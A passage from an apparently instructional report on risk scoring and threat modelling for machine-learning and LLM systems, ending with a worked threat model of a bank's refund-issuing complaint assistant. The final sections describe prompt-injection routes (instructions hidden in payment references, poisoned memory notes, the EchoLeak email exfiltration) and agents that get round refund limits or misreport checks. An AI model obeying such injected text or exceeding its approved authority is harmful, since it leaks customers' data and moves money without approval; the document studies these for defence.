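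The ISSRM formula also adds two of its factors and multiplies the sum by the third, which neither of two interpretations of the levels justifies. If each level represents a quantity ten times larger than the one below, the team should add all three levels, because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. If the levels are equal steps, the team should multiply all three, because the number of successful attacks is the number of attempts times the chance of success.

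Several of the methods in Mayer's survey don't calculate risk arithmetically. With NIST's 800-30 guide and CORAS, users look up the risk level in a table of likelihood against impact. Whoever fills in the table can rank a rare disaster above a frequent nuisance. EBIOS keeps its three ratings separate, so a reader can see why a risk is serious.

A team that prefers to multiply should use the scores only to sort risks into broad bands, such as "act now", "plan" and "watch". It should also check how easily a risk changes band by moving each rating up or down one level. If the likelihood of poisoning were 2 instead of 3, the score would fall from 18 to 15, the same drop that the safety questions would produce. A gap of three points is within the error of a single judgement, so the team shouldn't base an expensive decision on it.

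### Estimating the loss in money

For expensive decisions, the team can replace levels with numerical estimates. The usual measure is annual loss expectancy (ALE). To calculate it, the team multiplies the cost of each kind of incident by its yearly frequency and adds the results.

The boiler company puts a level 3 loss at €5 million. With one attempt a year and a 90% chance of success, the expected loss from poisoning is €4.5 million a year, which is not credible. The figure is too high because level 3 describes the worst realistic outcome, and most successful poisonings would injure nobody. The level scores contained the same mistake, but it wasn't obvious from a score of 18. The team therefore adds an estimate that one in 100 successful poisonings leads to a serious injury. This example ignores smaller losses for brevity.

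| Option | Chance of success | ALE | Saving | Cost | Net benefit | Net benefit per euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | €45,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Ticket approval | 20% | €10,000 | €35,000 | €12,000 | €23,000 | 1.9 |
| Safety questions | 50% | €25,000 | €20,000 | €3,600 | €16,400 | 4.6 |
| Both | 5% | €2,500 | €42,500 | €15,600 | €26,900 | 1.7 |

The last two columns show the common definitions of return on security investment, which are net benefit and net benefit per euro spent. The two can rank options differently because controls differ in cost, although Mayer calls them proportional because one is the other divided by the cost. Here, net benefit is highest with both controls, while net benefit per euro is highest with the safety questions alone. Net benefit is the better guide when the company is choosing how to treat one risk and can afford every option. The ratio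 is more useful when a fixed budget has to cover many risks.

The case for using both controls depends heavily on the estimate that 5% of attempts would succeed with both in place. If the two controls worked independently, about 11% would succeed, and adding the questions to ticket approval would gain the company only about €800 a year instead of €3,900.

None of these calculations can determine how much danger to customers is acceptable. The company should set that limit separately and use the money figures to choose between options that meet it.

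### FRAME: scoring attacks from published results

The estimates so far have come from the team's own judgement. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a largely automated method for people who know their system but not the research on attacking it. The method takes three inputs.

The first is a questionnaire about the system, the attacker's access to it and the harm that different failures would cause. Developers complete it for one kind of attacker at a time, such as a customer or an employee, and a language model rewords the questions to suit the system. Answers about access and harm become numbers from 0 to 1. The second is a list of attacks, prepared with expert help, which shows what each attack requires and damages. The third is a dataset of success rates from published papers.

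FRAME calculates the risk of each attack in four steps:

1. It multiplies the scores for everything the attack requires. It then takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
2. It finds the success rates of similar attacks on similar systems. If there is no exact match, it relaxes the criteria and gives looser matches less weight.
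3. It multiplies feasibility by success rate to get a likelihood. If an attack can work both digitally and physically, the combined likelihood is 1 − (1 − *L*₁)(1 − *L*₂), where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the separate likelihoods.
4. It multiplies the likelihood by the impact and by 10, with a maximum score of 10.

The impact score should rise with the number and severity of the harms. The formula 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)… does this, where each *s* is the severity of one harm. Anyone implementing it should check that the first "1 −" is included, because the product alone falls as the harm grows.

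Suppose an attack on the boiler assistant has a rescaled feasibility of 0.7 and a published success rate of 60%, so its likelihood is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If it causes two harms with severities of 0.5 and 0.8, the impact is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the risk is 0.42 × 0.9 × 10, or about 3.8.

#### Results on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems from different organisations, including a malware filter for email and a system that directs satellite beams. The one they describe in detail is an online shop's model that decides which product reviews to show first. The attacker can post reviews while posing as a buyer.

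The highest score, 5.98, was for an attack in which the attacker posts many versions of a review and watches which ones rise to the top. An attack practised first on an imitation of the model scored 5.59. Two attacks that slow the system down scored 2.85 and 2.74, and copying the model scored 2.68. The system's owners agreed with this ranking. They worried most about misleading reviews and expected users or administrators to notice delays quickly.

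Three experts in attacks on machine learning gave FRAME an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy across the six systems. For the individual attacks near the top of each list, they gave 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance. These ratings show that the results seemed sensible to the experts, but they and the owners saw FRAME's answers before giving their own opinions, which makes agreement more likely. It would have been a stronger test to have them rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's answers, or to carry out some of the attacks.

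#### Limits of the scores

FRAME's likelihood doesn't include how often anyone tries an attack, so an easy attack that nobody has a reason to attempt can score higher than a harder one that criminals use every week.

The rescaling also makes scores from different systems hard to compare, because the most feasible attack always gets 1, even on a well-protected system. If a company made every attack half as feasible, the rescaled values would barely change.

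Computer vision accounts for 56% of the dataset's publications, and vision papers outnumbered language papers by about ten to one from 2017 to 2021. The boiler assistant's scores could therefore depend on loosely related results. A language model extracted the records, and their average accuracy was 0.8 in a manual check of 50.

Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after adding a control. For adversarial retraining, which trains a model on examples of attacks, they multiply the old score by the attack's success rate after retraining. With a rate of 30%, the review attack's score falls from 5.98 to 1.80, which moves it from first to fourth in the ranking.

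This counts the success rate twice, because the old score already includes the original rate. The correct multiplier is the new rate divided by the old one. If the attack originally succeeded 60% of the time, the multiplier would be 0.5 and the new score 2.99, so the attack would still rank first. FRAME also leaves out the cost of controls, so a company would have to add it before using FRAME to choose between controls.

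### An earlier method based on weights

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) scores controls, which it calls "evaluation factors", rather than attacks. One example is the quality of data labels. Each control has six base weights from 0 to 5 for how much it helps each of confidentiality, integrity and availability before an incident and after one. The organisation gives each asset a value from 1 to 100 and rates from 0 to 5 how much each control helps each asset.

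For a given asset and criterion, the weight of control *i* is:

*w*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / (*b*₁*m*₁ + *b*₂*m*₂ + …)

Here *b* is the control's base weight and *m* is its rating for that asset. In the paper's invented example, two controls protect an asset's confidentiality before an incident. One has *b* = 2 and *m* = 2, and the other has *b* = 4 and *m* = 5. The products *bm* are 4 and 20, so the controls' weights are 4/24 ≈ 0.17 and 20/24 ≈ 0.83.

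The organisation then scores how well it has implemented each control, from 0 to 1. If it has fully implemented the weaker control and half implemented the stronger, the asset's protection is 0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.5, or about 0.58. To get the total coverage, the organisation multiplies each asset's protection by that asset's share of the total value and adds the results.

A team can change one implementation score at a time to see which control affects the total most, and so quickly find which scores need careful checking. But the method doesn't account for how likely any threat is, so it measures protection rather than risk.

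Because the relative weights always add up to 1, a weak control can look complete if it is the only one. In the example, the only control protecting the second asset has a base weight of just 1 out of 5 for availability before an incident, but its relative weight is 1.00. Fully implementing it would give that asset a perfect score.

Breier and colleagues also try to find the best balance between cost and protection. They assume that costs rise steeply when an organisation begins a control and again when it tries to perfect it:

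cost = ((2*S* − 1)³ + 1) × maximum cost / 2

For a single control, the cost per unit of protection is lowest when the implementation score *S* is 0.75, whatever the control does and however expensive it is. The best scores in the three-control example are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, all close to that value. So the advice to implement everything about three-quarters of the way comes mostly from the assumed curve. A company would do better to get actual prices for a few realistic versions of each control.

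### Where likelihoods can come from

Mayer notes that organisations often use past incidents, their own or those reported across their industry, and that a lack of useful data is a main disadvantage of quantitative methods. The problem is worse for a new kind of system. Even if the boiler assistant has run for two years and nobody has noticed a poisoning attempt, attempts may not be very rare. As a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing happens in *t* years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*t* a year, at 95% confidence. For two years, that is 1.5 attempts a year, and the rule assumes that the company would have noticed every attempt.

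Other sources can help, but the team has to know whether each one is about attempts or about success:

| Source | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own logs | Attempts | They miss attacks that nobody recognised |
| Incidents reported by similar companies | Attempts | Many companies don't report them |
| Published experiments | Chance of success | The tested system may be very different |
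| The company's own tests | Chance of success | The testers may be more or less skilled than real attackers |
| Expert judgement | Either | Experts may share the same mistaken assumptions |

For example, the 78% success rate in Karagjaur's jailbreak test belongs in the vulnerability column. It doesn't measure how many customers will attempt a jailbreak, and entering it as the likelihood as well would count the same evidence twice.

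When the team has to rely on judgement, it can consider an attacker's motivation, capabilities and resources, as suggested by ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard on security risk. Someone with a grudge against the boiler company can submit a false ticket in minutes, whereas stealing parameters by measuring a server's power consumption takes equipment and physical access. This difference supports rating poisoning as more likely than parameter theft, though it doesn't give a number for either.

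People should make their estimates separately before discussing them, and give ranges instead of single figures. For example, one person might expect between one attack attempt every five years and five a year. Software can then calculate the loss thousands of times with values drawn from these ranges, as ThreatFinderAI does to estimate the risk that remains after treatment.

Often the team only needs to know whether the likelihood is high enough for a control to pay for itself. Ticket approval saves €35,000 for each yearly attempt and costs €12,000, so it pays for itself above 0.34 attempts a year, or about one every three years. The safety questions pay for themselves above 0.18 attempts a year, or about one every five and a half years. People who can't agree on an exact rate may still agree that it is above these thresholds.

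### When a score goes out of date

The parts of a risk score go out of date at different rates. The impact changes slowly, because customers will still be at risk from bad repair advice next year. The chance of success can change whenever researchers publish an attack or the company installs a new model. The number of attempts can rise suddenly if someone releases a free program that automates an attack that used to require an expert.

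Suppose the company introduces ticket approval and lowers the poisoning score from 18 to 12. A year later, such a program increases attempts from one a year to ten and raises their chance of success from 20% to 50%. Both ratings go up by one level:

(4 + 3 − 1) × 3 = 18

The score has returned to its original value, although the company's control still works as designed. The expected loss has risen much further, from €10,000 to €250,000 a year. A company relying only on the score could badly underestimate the change.

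Automated methods don't remove this problem. Shapira and colleagues designed their dataset so that software can add new papers regularly, but it includes only papers from selected journals and conferences. Attackers can use a technique before any of them publishes a paper on it. The dataset goes back to 2010, and the formula for success rates gives less weight to results from dissimilar systems but not to older results.

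The company should therefore store the likelihood, vulnerability and impact separately, each with its date, its source and the name of the person who set it. When something changes, that person can revise one rating without repeating the whole assessment. A review every six months is a reasonable minimum for the highest risks. The company should bring the review forward if there is a new model version, a newly published attack on a similar system, a change in who can reach the assistant or a real incident.

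## What tools and user studies show

An asset-based threat model is useful only if an ordinary team can build one and other people can understand it. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on students or small groups.

### How ThreatFinderAI works

ThreatFinderAI is an open-source web tool for people who know the system but not the research on attacks. It guides the user through seven steps, which von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues describe in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024):

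1. State what the system is for, and choose one key asset and one key security property.
2. Draw the system.
3. Let the software extract a list of assets from the drawing.
4. Get a list of threats to those assets.
5. Decide which threats are relevant and add them to the threat model.
6. Choose controls from the tool's suggestions.
7. Estimate the remaining risk in money.

A team that only wants to design a secure system can stop after the sixth step.

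The user draws with a library of 72 shapes, each with a hidden label for its category, such as data, model or infrastructure. The labels let the software recognise a box as training data, whatever the user writes on it. Von der Assen and colleagues advise users to draw the whole life cycle, including work that other companies do, such as collecting the data behind a published model.

The threats come from a knowledge graph, which is a set of linked records. The developers built it from ENISA's report on AI threats, OWASP's AI Exchange and MITRE's ATLAS, and linked each threat to a type of asset and a stage of the life cycle. When the drawing contains training data, the software looks up the threats linked to training data. The software uses stored copies of these catalogues, so a team should check how old the copies are.

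The software finds controls in much the same way, by the threat's life cycle stage and the type of asset. This is less exact than the links in a threat-to-requirement table, so a control may appear because it belongs to the right stage, even if it doesn't address the weakness in question.

In the last step, the user estimates the lowest and highest number of incidents, the lowest and highest cost of each, and how confident they are in both ranges. The software models the cost of each incident with a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few very large losses, and the number of incidents with a Poisson distribution, which is common for rare events. It then simulates the total loss 100,000 times. The "optimistic" result is the loss that 80% of the simulations exceed, the "expected" result is the loss that half exceed, and the "pessimistic" result is the loss that 20% exceed.

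The drawing never leaves the user's browser. Only the numbers for the simulation go to a server.

### Seven people and a healthcare platform

Von der Assen and colleagues tested the tool on a still-developing platform for sharing clinical data and training models on that data. Four experts (two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science) first made a threat model by hand. They diagrammed the system, searched industry reports and research papers for attacks, and recorded 44 threats.

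Seven other people then tried to recreate the model with ThreatFinderAI, after a video tutorial and a description of the platform. None reported any knowledge of cybersecurity. Two had master's degrees in data science, three had bachelor's degrees in software or information systems, and the others had studied pharmacy and law.

The experts judged that four of the seven participants had found every relevant threat. These were the two data scientists, one of the software graduates and, surprisingly, the pharmacist, who had found it hard to identify the assets. The paper's summary reads as if all seven had succeeded. The sample is also so small that the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate runs from 25% to 84%.

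The participants also rated the tool on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored out of 100. The scores ranged from 45 to 85 and averaged about 62. The three people who missed threats gave the three lowest scores. The tool may have been too hard for them, or they may have struggled with the AI system itself and blamed the tool.

Finding every threat was also easier than it sounds, because the knowledge graph's 96 threats include all 44 on the experts' list. Someone who drew every component and accepted every suggestion would find all 44, but would also keep up to 52 threats that the experts had left out. Von der Assen and colleagues note that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but they don't report how many each participant kept.

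Every participant used the tool, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. A second group using an ordinary drawing program and the same three catalogues would have provided a comparison. The experts also judged the participants' work against their own list, which may be incomplete. If the experts had read the same reports that the tool's developers used, an attack missing from those reports would be missing from both the participants' work and the experts' list.

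### A law firm's letters

The second test was a case study at a legal advisory company that was thinking of using a large language model to draft objection letters. The model would run on another company's cloud platform and use customer records and case files. The company chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the key property. It considered the integrity of the letters less critical because an adviser would check each one, and availability less critical because staff could still write letters by hand.

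An architect who specialised in cloud systems drew the design, and ThreatFinderAI found ten assets in it. It displayed the four that were relevant to confidentiality: customer information, case files, prompts and outputs. For customer information it suggested six threats. The architect removed those that arise only during model development, which left three:

- Customer data could leak to the model's provider through the prompt.
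- The output could contain sensitive data or copyrighted text.
- Someone could steal data from the existing customer database.

The company already knew about the last one. For the other two, it decided that the design should remove personal details from prompts automatically, log the input and output, and require a person to review each letter. The tool helped an architect who didn't know the OWASP catalogue choose sensible controls. However, the logs would be another store of confidential information, with its own threats.

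Choosing one key property at the start saves time but can hide threats. The case files come from an outside service, and a false statement or hidden instruction in one of them could change a letter. If the company chose confidentiality as the key property, it would rely on the adviser to notice the change, and an adviser who has approved hundreds of good letters may read the next one less carefully.

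The company then estimated the losses that might remain. The table shows its estimates for ten years and the tool's results, in Swiss francs.

| Loss | Number of incidents | Cost of each | Confidence | Optimistic | Expected | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 90% | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 90% | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
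| Legal dispute | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 95% | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

Von der Assen and colleagues conclude that the new system could pose a strategic risk, but the tool's results don't fit the estimates. The tool gives a 20% chance that legal disputes will total 582,141 francs. That would take at least two disputes, yet the estimate was no more than one, with 95% confidence. For lost customers, the pessimistic result is higher than 2.5 million francs, the cost of five incidents at the maximum price. If the results are annual, as the paper also says, the mismatch is much worse.

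A rough check by hand takes a minute. About three incidents at 250,000 francs each would cost 750,000 francs over ten years, less than half of the "expected" 1.8 million. The error could be in the software or only in the printed tables. Either way, a team should do this multiplication before showing a simulated loss to its managers.

The case study couldn't show whether the list of threats was complete, because nobody made a second threat model to compare it with. The company also refused to publish its architecture, so outsiders can't look for gaps. The company had not built the system yet, so there were no incidents to compare with the estimates.

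Von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues demonstrate *ThreatFinderAI* on a customer-service assistant much like the boiler company's. The drawing has three trust boundaries, around the public website, the company's private cloud and the outside model provider. The main threat is that personal details typed by customers go to the provider, and the suggested control is to remove unnecessary data from prompts. The demonstration is a useful tutorial, but a presenter carried out every step, so it provides no evidence of how well other users would manage.

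### Karagjaur's web page

Karagjaur turned the thesis's diagrams and appendices into an interactive web page, because the material was too long and complex to use easily on paper. A user clicks on a business asset in the class diagram to see a diagram of the threats to it. Clicking on a threat leads to its description, the security requirement and possible controls. Users can open the three process diagrams from a menu. Karagjaur has also published the code, so a company can run its own copy.

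The page is easier to search than a long appendix, but users have to do more of the analysis than in ThreatFinderAI. The page shows everyone the same general model, and under its instructions, users must work out for themselves which assets their system has. If one of those assets isn't in the diagram, they can't select it.

Karagjaur expects the page to help machine learning engineers find threats quickly and security analysts assess risks. No outside practitioner tested it, and Karagjaur lists the lack of interviews with experienced third parties as a limitation of the thesis. Even a small test would be informative, such as asking five engineers to find every threat to stored embeddings using the page, then every threat to a different asset using the thesis, and comparing the time taken and mistakes made.

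### Tables or diagrams?

More people usually read a threat model than make it. Managers use it to approve spending, and developers use it to decide what to build. Researchers have therefore tested whether people understand security risks better from tables or diagrams.

*Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, by Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, compared a table in the style of NIST's risk guide with a diagram in CORAS, a graphical method. CORAS diagrams use icons for attackers, weaknesses, harmful events, assets and treatments, and lines to show how an attack leads to harm. The table and diagram contained the same risks. Participants had 40 minutes to answer 12 questions, such as which assets a particular event could harm.

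The researchers scored the answers with two measures:

precision = correct items in the answer / all items in the answer

recall = correct items in the answer / all items that should be in it

Suppose four threats could harm the boiler company's support tickets. A reader who names three threats, two of them correctly, has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/4. Low recall is probably more dangerous than low precision in a threat model, because people can question a wrong threat but won't notice a missing one.

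The first study had 69 students in Italy and Brazil, each of whom saw only one version. The second had 83 students and recent graduates in Italy, who used a table for one system and a diagram for another. Tables gave better results in both:

| Study | Participants | Measure | Table | Icon diagram | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69 | Precision | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| | | Recall | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
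| Second | 83 | Precision | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| | | Recall | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.35 |

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Labunets and colleagues count values of 0.8 or more as large. For every five items, people with diagrams missed about one more than people with tables.

The researchers did not expect this result, because some of them had helped to invent a well-known graphical method and an established theory predicts that diagrams are better for questions about how things are connected. Their explanation is that each row of a table already follows one path from an attacker to a harm. In a diagram, someone who has found one path has to go back to a fork to follow the next branch, which is easy to miss.

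Harder questions reduced the advantage of tables only slightly. The researchers rated difficulty by counting the clues in a question, the relations a reader had to follow and any judgements the reader had to make, such as picking the most serious consequence. They combined precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one score, *F* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). In the second study, the score for tables fell from 0.93 on simple questions to 0.89 on complex ones, while the score for diagrams fell from 0.76 to 0.73. But these were small models, and a table with hundreds of rows might be harder to use.

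#### A test with professionals

The diagrams may have done badly because readers had to remember what each icon meant, whereas a table has column headings. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017), in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, tested this on 61 professionals who averaged more than nine years' experience. One group had a table, another had the icon diagram, and a third had the same diagram with plain UML-style boxes, each labelled with its type.

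| Version | Participants | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 21 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Diagram with labelled boxes | 20 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Diagram with icons | 20 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Tables again did best, so the earlier results weren't just due to students' inexperience. Labels seem to help, but the evidence is weaker. The gap in recall between the two diagrams had a *p*-value of 0.04, above the stricter limit of 0.017 that the researchers set because they were making several comparisons.

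A mistake in the questionnaire may have exaggerated the advantage of tables. Five of the 12 questions for the diagram groups contained terms from the table, so Labunets and colleagues dropped those questions for everyone. But people had already spent time on them, and any confusion could have affected their other answers.

#### What this means for asset diagrams

None of these experiments tested asset diagrams, so they give teams no reason to stop drawing them. A CORAS diagram contains threats and treatments, which makes it an alternative to the threat table, not to the asset diagram. The experiments also tested how well people read a finished model, which is a different task from finding threats.

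Diagrams may be more useful for finding threats. Labunets and colleagues review experiments by Stålhane and Sindre in which people looked for hazards in either written scenarios or sequence diagrams, which show the messages that parts of a system exchange. People using the written scenarios found more threats involving users' behaviour, while those using the diagrams found more involving the system's internal workings. Abrahão and colleagues, in five experiments with 112 participants, found that people understood a written specification better when it came with sequence diagrams.

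The boiler company should therefore use the asset diagram while it looks for threats, and give the table to the people who have to act on them. Several details would make the pair easier to use:

- Every box and line in the diagram has a written label that matches the table.
- A threat that can arrive through two system assets gets two rows, so that each row follows one path.
- The table is a spreadsheet that readers can sort and filter.

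The company can also adapt the researchers' test by asking three colleagues who didn't work on the threat model to use the table to answer five questions, such as "Which threats could change the fine-tuned parameters?", and calculating their recall. If they miss many entries, the company should fix the table before developers rely on it.

### What practitioners say

Interviews can reveal problems that a timed test would miss. Before the experiments, Labunets and colleagues asked 20 air traffic management professionals, with an average of 17.5 years' work experience, what makes a security risk assessment successful. One theme was whether people could understand the results. One interviewee warned that colleagues may use the same words but think of totally different things, a problem that ISSRM's fixed vocabulary is meant to solve. Some interviewees thought a graphical overview worked best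 for people who make the basic decisions, and that other people would need the operational details.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports more recent interviews with staff in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. It covers how they use language models and what risks they see, rather than how they threat-model AI systems. The interviewers first let people describe problems in their own words, then presented five risks they had chosen with two senior AI researchers. These included biased output, performance that gets worse over time, and relying on the model so much that people stop checking it.

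A company can use the same order in its own threat modelling. If the boiler company shows its engineers a list of attacks at the start of a meeting, they will probably discuss that list. If it first asks what worries them, it may hear about the old test address that bypasses the filter, which no public catalogue could contain.

### Language models that draft threat models

Tools such as STRIDEgpt, IriusRisk and ThreatCanvas can draft much of a threat model from information about a system. In some products, a language model only helps to describe or draw the system, and fixed rules select the threats. In others, the language model also writes the threats. The drafts can resemble threat models made by hand, but can include assets that the system doesn't have.

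An invented asset is particularly damaging in an asset-based model because everything else depends on the assets. If a draft wrongly gives the boiler assistant a payment database, it may also list several threats to that database, with a requirement and controls for each. Deleting the asset removes all these rows at once. A missing asset is harder to notice because its threats are missing too and the remaining rows look correct.

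ThreatFinderAI takes its threats from fixed catalogues, which keeps it from listing made-up attacks but also from suggesting new ones. Its developers planned to add language models and have experts judge the results. Wäspi worked on such an approach in a master's thesis supervised by von der Assen, *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach* (2025).

#### Measuring a draft

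Testing a drafting tool by comparing its output with a threat model made by people means treating the people's list as complete. Suppose the boiler company's team lists 25 valid threats and a tool lists 40, of which 20 match the team's. A reviewer finds that eight of the other 20 are real threats the team missed and 12 are wrong.

| Comparison | Tool's precision | Tool's recall |
|---|---|---|
| With the team's list only | 20/40 = 50% | 20/25 = 80% |
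| With all 33 valid threats | 28/40 = 70% | 28/33 = 85% |

By the second measure, the team's own recall is 25/33, or 76%, so the tool found more of the known threats than the team did. It also produced 12 false entries that someone had to identify. The two lists together are better than either alone if the company has time for the review. ThreatFinderAI's experiment has the same difficulty, since some of the 52 extra threats in its knowledge graph may have been relevant ones that the experts missed.

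#### What the reviewer must check

A fluent draft can look finished when it isn't. The reviewer should start with the assets, because mistakes there affect everything else:

- **Assets.** Find each one in the real system or its contracts. Then go through the company's own diagram and look for anything the draft has left out.
- **Links and gaps.** Run the same checks as on a threat table that people made, including the search for security criteria without threats.
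- **Existing controls.** Ask for evidence that each one is switched on. A draft may assume that the server encrypts its disks because most servers of that kind do.
- **Scores.** Replace any likelihood that has no source. The language model doesn't know how often people attack this company unless someone has given it that information.

The company also has to decide what it can safely submit. A full description of the system and its weaknesses would help an attacker, and a company using a hosted tool sends that description to another organisation. The boiler company could leave out server addresses and the names of staff and suppliers, or run a model on its own computers.

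The reviewer should write a short list of threats before opening the draft. Otherwise the draft may shape what they look for, and they could approve a list that misses the same threats they first overlooked. Twenty minutes with the asset diagram is enough to list about ten threats. If the draft lacks several of them, the team should go back to the diagram and search for threats itself rather than repair the draft.

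## A worked threat model for an assistant that uses tools

The boiler company's assistant can only give answers. An assistant that can also move money can cause harm in more ways, and Karagjaur's seven business assets don't cover most of them. The example below is a complaint-handling assistant at a fictional bank, and all the costs and attack rates are invented.

The assistant handles 4,000 complaints a month. Customers write to it through a form behind the bank's login page. It looks up their accounts, searches the bank's internal policies, reads its own notes on their earlier complaints, and replies by email. It may refund a fee of up to €50 by itself, and it sends larger claims to a human complaint handler with a recommendation. If one message raises two problems, it can open a second complaint. The language model belongs to a supplier, which runs it on its own servers and charges by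 use. The bank hasn't fine-tuned it.

### Adding the missing assets

Only three of Karagjaur's seven assets fit the bank well. Customers' messages are input data, the policy search index contains embeddings, and the bank's routine for changing and testing the assistant is a development process. The training data, parameters and operational data mostly belong to the supplier, and the bank has no trade secrets in the system.

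The team adds seven business assets and rates them, along with customers' messages, on the 0-to-3 scale the boiler company used.

| Business asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' messages | 3 | 2 | 1 | A message may give the new address of someone who has left a violent partner |
| Replies | 3 | 2 | 1 | They may repeat what is in the messages |
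| Actions, such as refunds | 2 | 2 | 1 | A wrong refund costs money, and a wrong refusal may break the law |
| System prompt | 1 | 2 | 1 | It contains the rules for refunds but no secrets |
| Retrieved documents | 1 | 2 | 1 | The assistant treats them as the bank's policy |
| Memory | 3 | 2 | 0 | The notes summarise private messages, but handlers can work without them |
| Tool credentials | 2 | 2 | 1 | A thief could use them to issue refunds |
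| Delegated authority | 0 | 2 | 1 | The assistant must be able to do what the bank has approved and nothing more |

Replies and actions need separate entries because the bank can correct a wrong sentence more easily than it can recover a payment. Credentials and authority also need separate entries. Copying the payment credential breaches its confidentiality. If a customer talks the assistant into an improper refund, the credential is still secret, but the assistant has used the bank's authority for a purpose the bank never approved. Authority can be a business asset in ISSRM, since Karagjaur includes capabilities among immaterial business assets.

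The assistant's memory deserves close attention, even though it stores only short notes. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation by a leader of OWASP's work on AI agents, describes a trend towards adapting assistants through memory instead of retraining. This moves the risks of fine-tuning from a controlled training process into the live system. The bank doesn't train anything, but a customer who can influence the notes can still change how the assistant behaves next month.

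Microsoft recommends listing the correctness of responses and users' trust as assets. The bank treats correctness as part of the integrity of replies. It doesn't list trust because customers lose trust after something else has gone wrong, which makes the loss an impact in ISSRM.

### Changing the diagram

The team first draws the model in the centre, as Karagjaur does, but the model has only two connections, one for the prompt it receives and one for the text it returns. Most of the lines lead to the bank's own program that assembles the prompt, so the team puts this prompt assembler in the centre instead.

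Other boxes send the assembler the customer's message, documents from the policy search, notes from the memory store, and results from tools. The assembler adds the system prompt and sends everything to a box labelled with the supplier's name. The model's output goes to a tool gateway, which can look up an account, issue a refund, send a reply, save a note or open a complaint. Complaint handlers and their approval screen also have boxes.

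Two of the arrows loop back to the assembler. One returns tool results during the same complaint, and the other returns saved notes during later complaints. In the terms of *Threat Modeling for AI*, a customer who can *contribute* to the input can *influence* the output. If the assistant saves part of that output as a note, the customer can also influence future input, even after the original message is gone.

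The team needs three trust boundaries. Two are where the operator changes, between the customer and the bank and between the bank and the supplier. The third is in front of the tool gateway, because the requests that reach it come from a model that has just read text written by outsiders. A rule based only on operators would miss this boundary, since the bank operates both the assembler and the gateway. Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right and warns that AI systems often fail in the gaps between components.

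Microsoft also advises teams to record which actions need human approval and how the system enforces that approval. When the bank's team records this beside each tool, it finds that only a sentence in the system prompt enforces the €50 limit. This is a serious weakness because the payment service would accept a refund of any size.

### Searching for threats

Lecture slides from UT Austin, crediting OpenAI, offer a simple way to search this diagram for attacks. Every attack pairs an untrusted *source*, such as an email or an out-of-date file, with a dangerous *sink*, a tool that can change or disclose something. The model reads its instructions and the untrusted text as the same kind of tokens, so text from any source might trigger any sink.

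The bank has four sources (messages, documents, notes and tool results) and three sinks (refunds, replies and saved notes), which makes 12 pairs. The team leaves out the tool for opening complaints because it moves no money and reveals no information.

Tool results are the easiest source to overlook because they come from the bank's own records. But an account record includes payment references, which are written by the sender. A fraudster could send a customer one cent and put instructions to the assistant in the reference. The assistant would then read them when it retrieved the record to handle a complaint from that customer.

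The team checks its 12 pairs against *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which introduces ten risk categories and connects most of them to real incidents or demonstrated attacks.

| OWASP category | What goes wrong | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Outside text replaces the agent's task | A payment reference tells the assistant to email account details to a stranger |
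| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | The assistant refunds a fee that the customer never paid |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent leaks credentials or acts with too much access | The payment credential appears in a log |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside model, tool or prompt changes the agent's behaviour | The supplier's next model follows hidden instructions more readily |
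| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | No tool runs code |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information enters the agent's memory | A note records a fee waiver that nobody granted |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | The bank has only one agent |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through linked systems | One wrong policy document leads to hundreds of wrong refusals |
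| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | A handler approves a large refund without checking it |
| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose | The assistant gets round a limit without any attacker |

EchoLeak is a well-known case of the first category. In that attack, hidden text in an email caused Microsoft's Copilot to send private data out of an organisation. In Sotiropoulos's example of misplaced trust, which is close to the bank's situation, an assistant reports that it has verified a supplier payment against policy, but a poisoned note has corrupted its check, and a finance employee approves a fraudulent payment.

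OWASP's separate list for language model applications also has a new edition, which replaces the 2025 list that Karagjaur used. SC Media reports that prompt injection is still first and that excessive agency, which means giving a system too much freedom to act, is third. According to OWASP (2026), the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents. This makes the ranking more useful than one based only on expert opinion, but the bank can't use it to estimate how often people will attack a complaints service, because it covers all kinds of applications.

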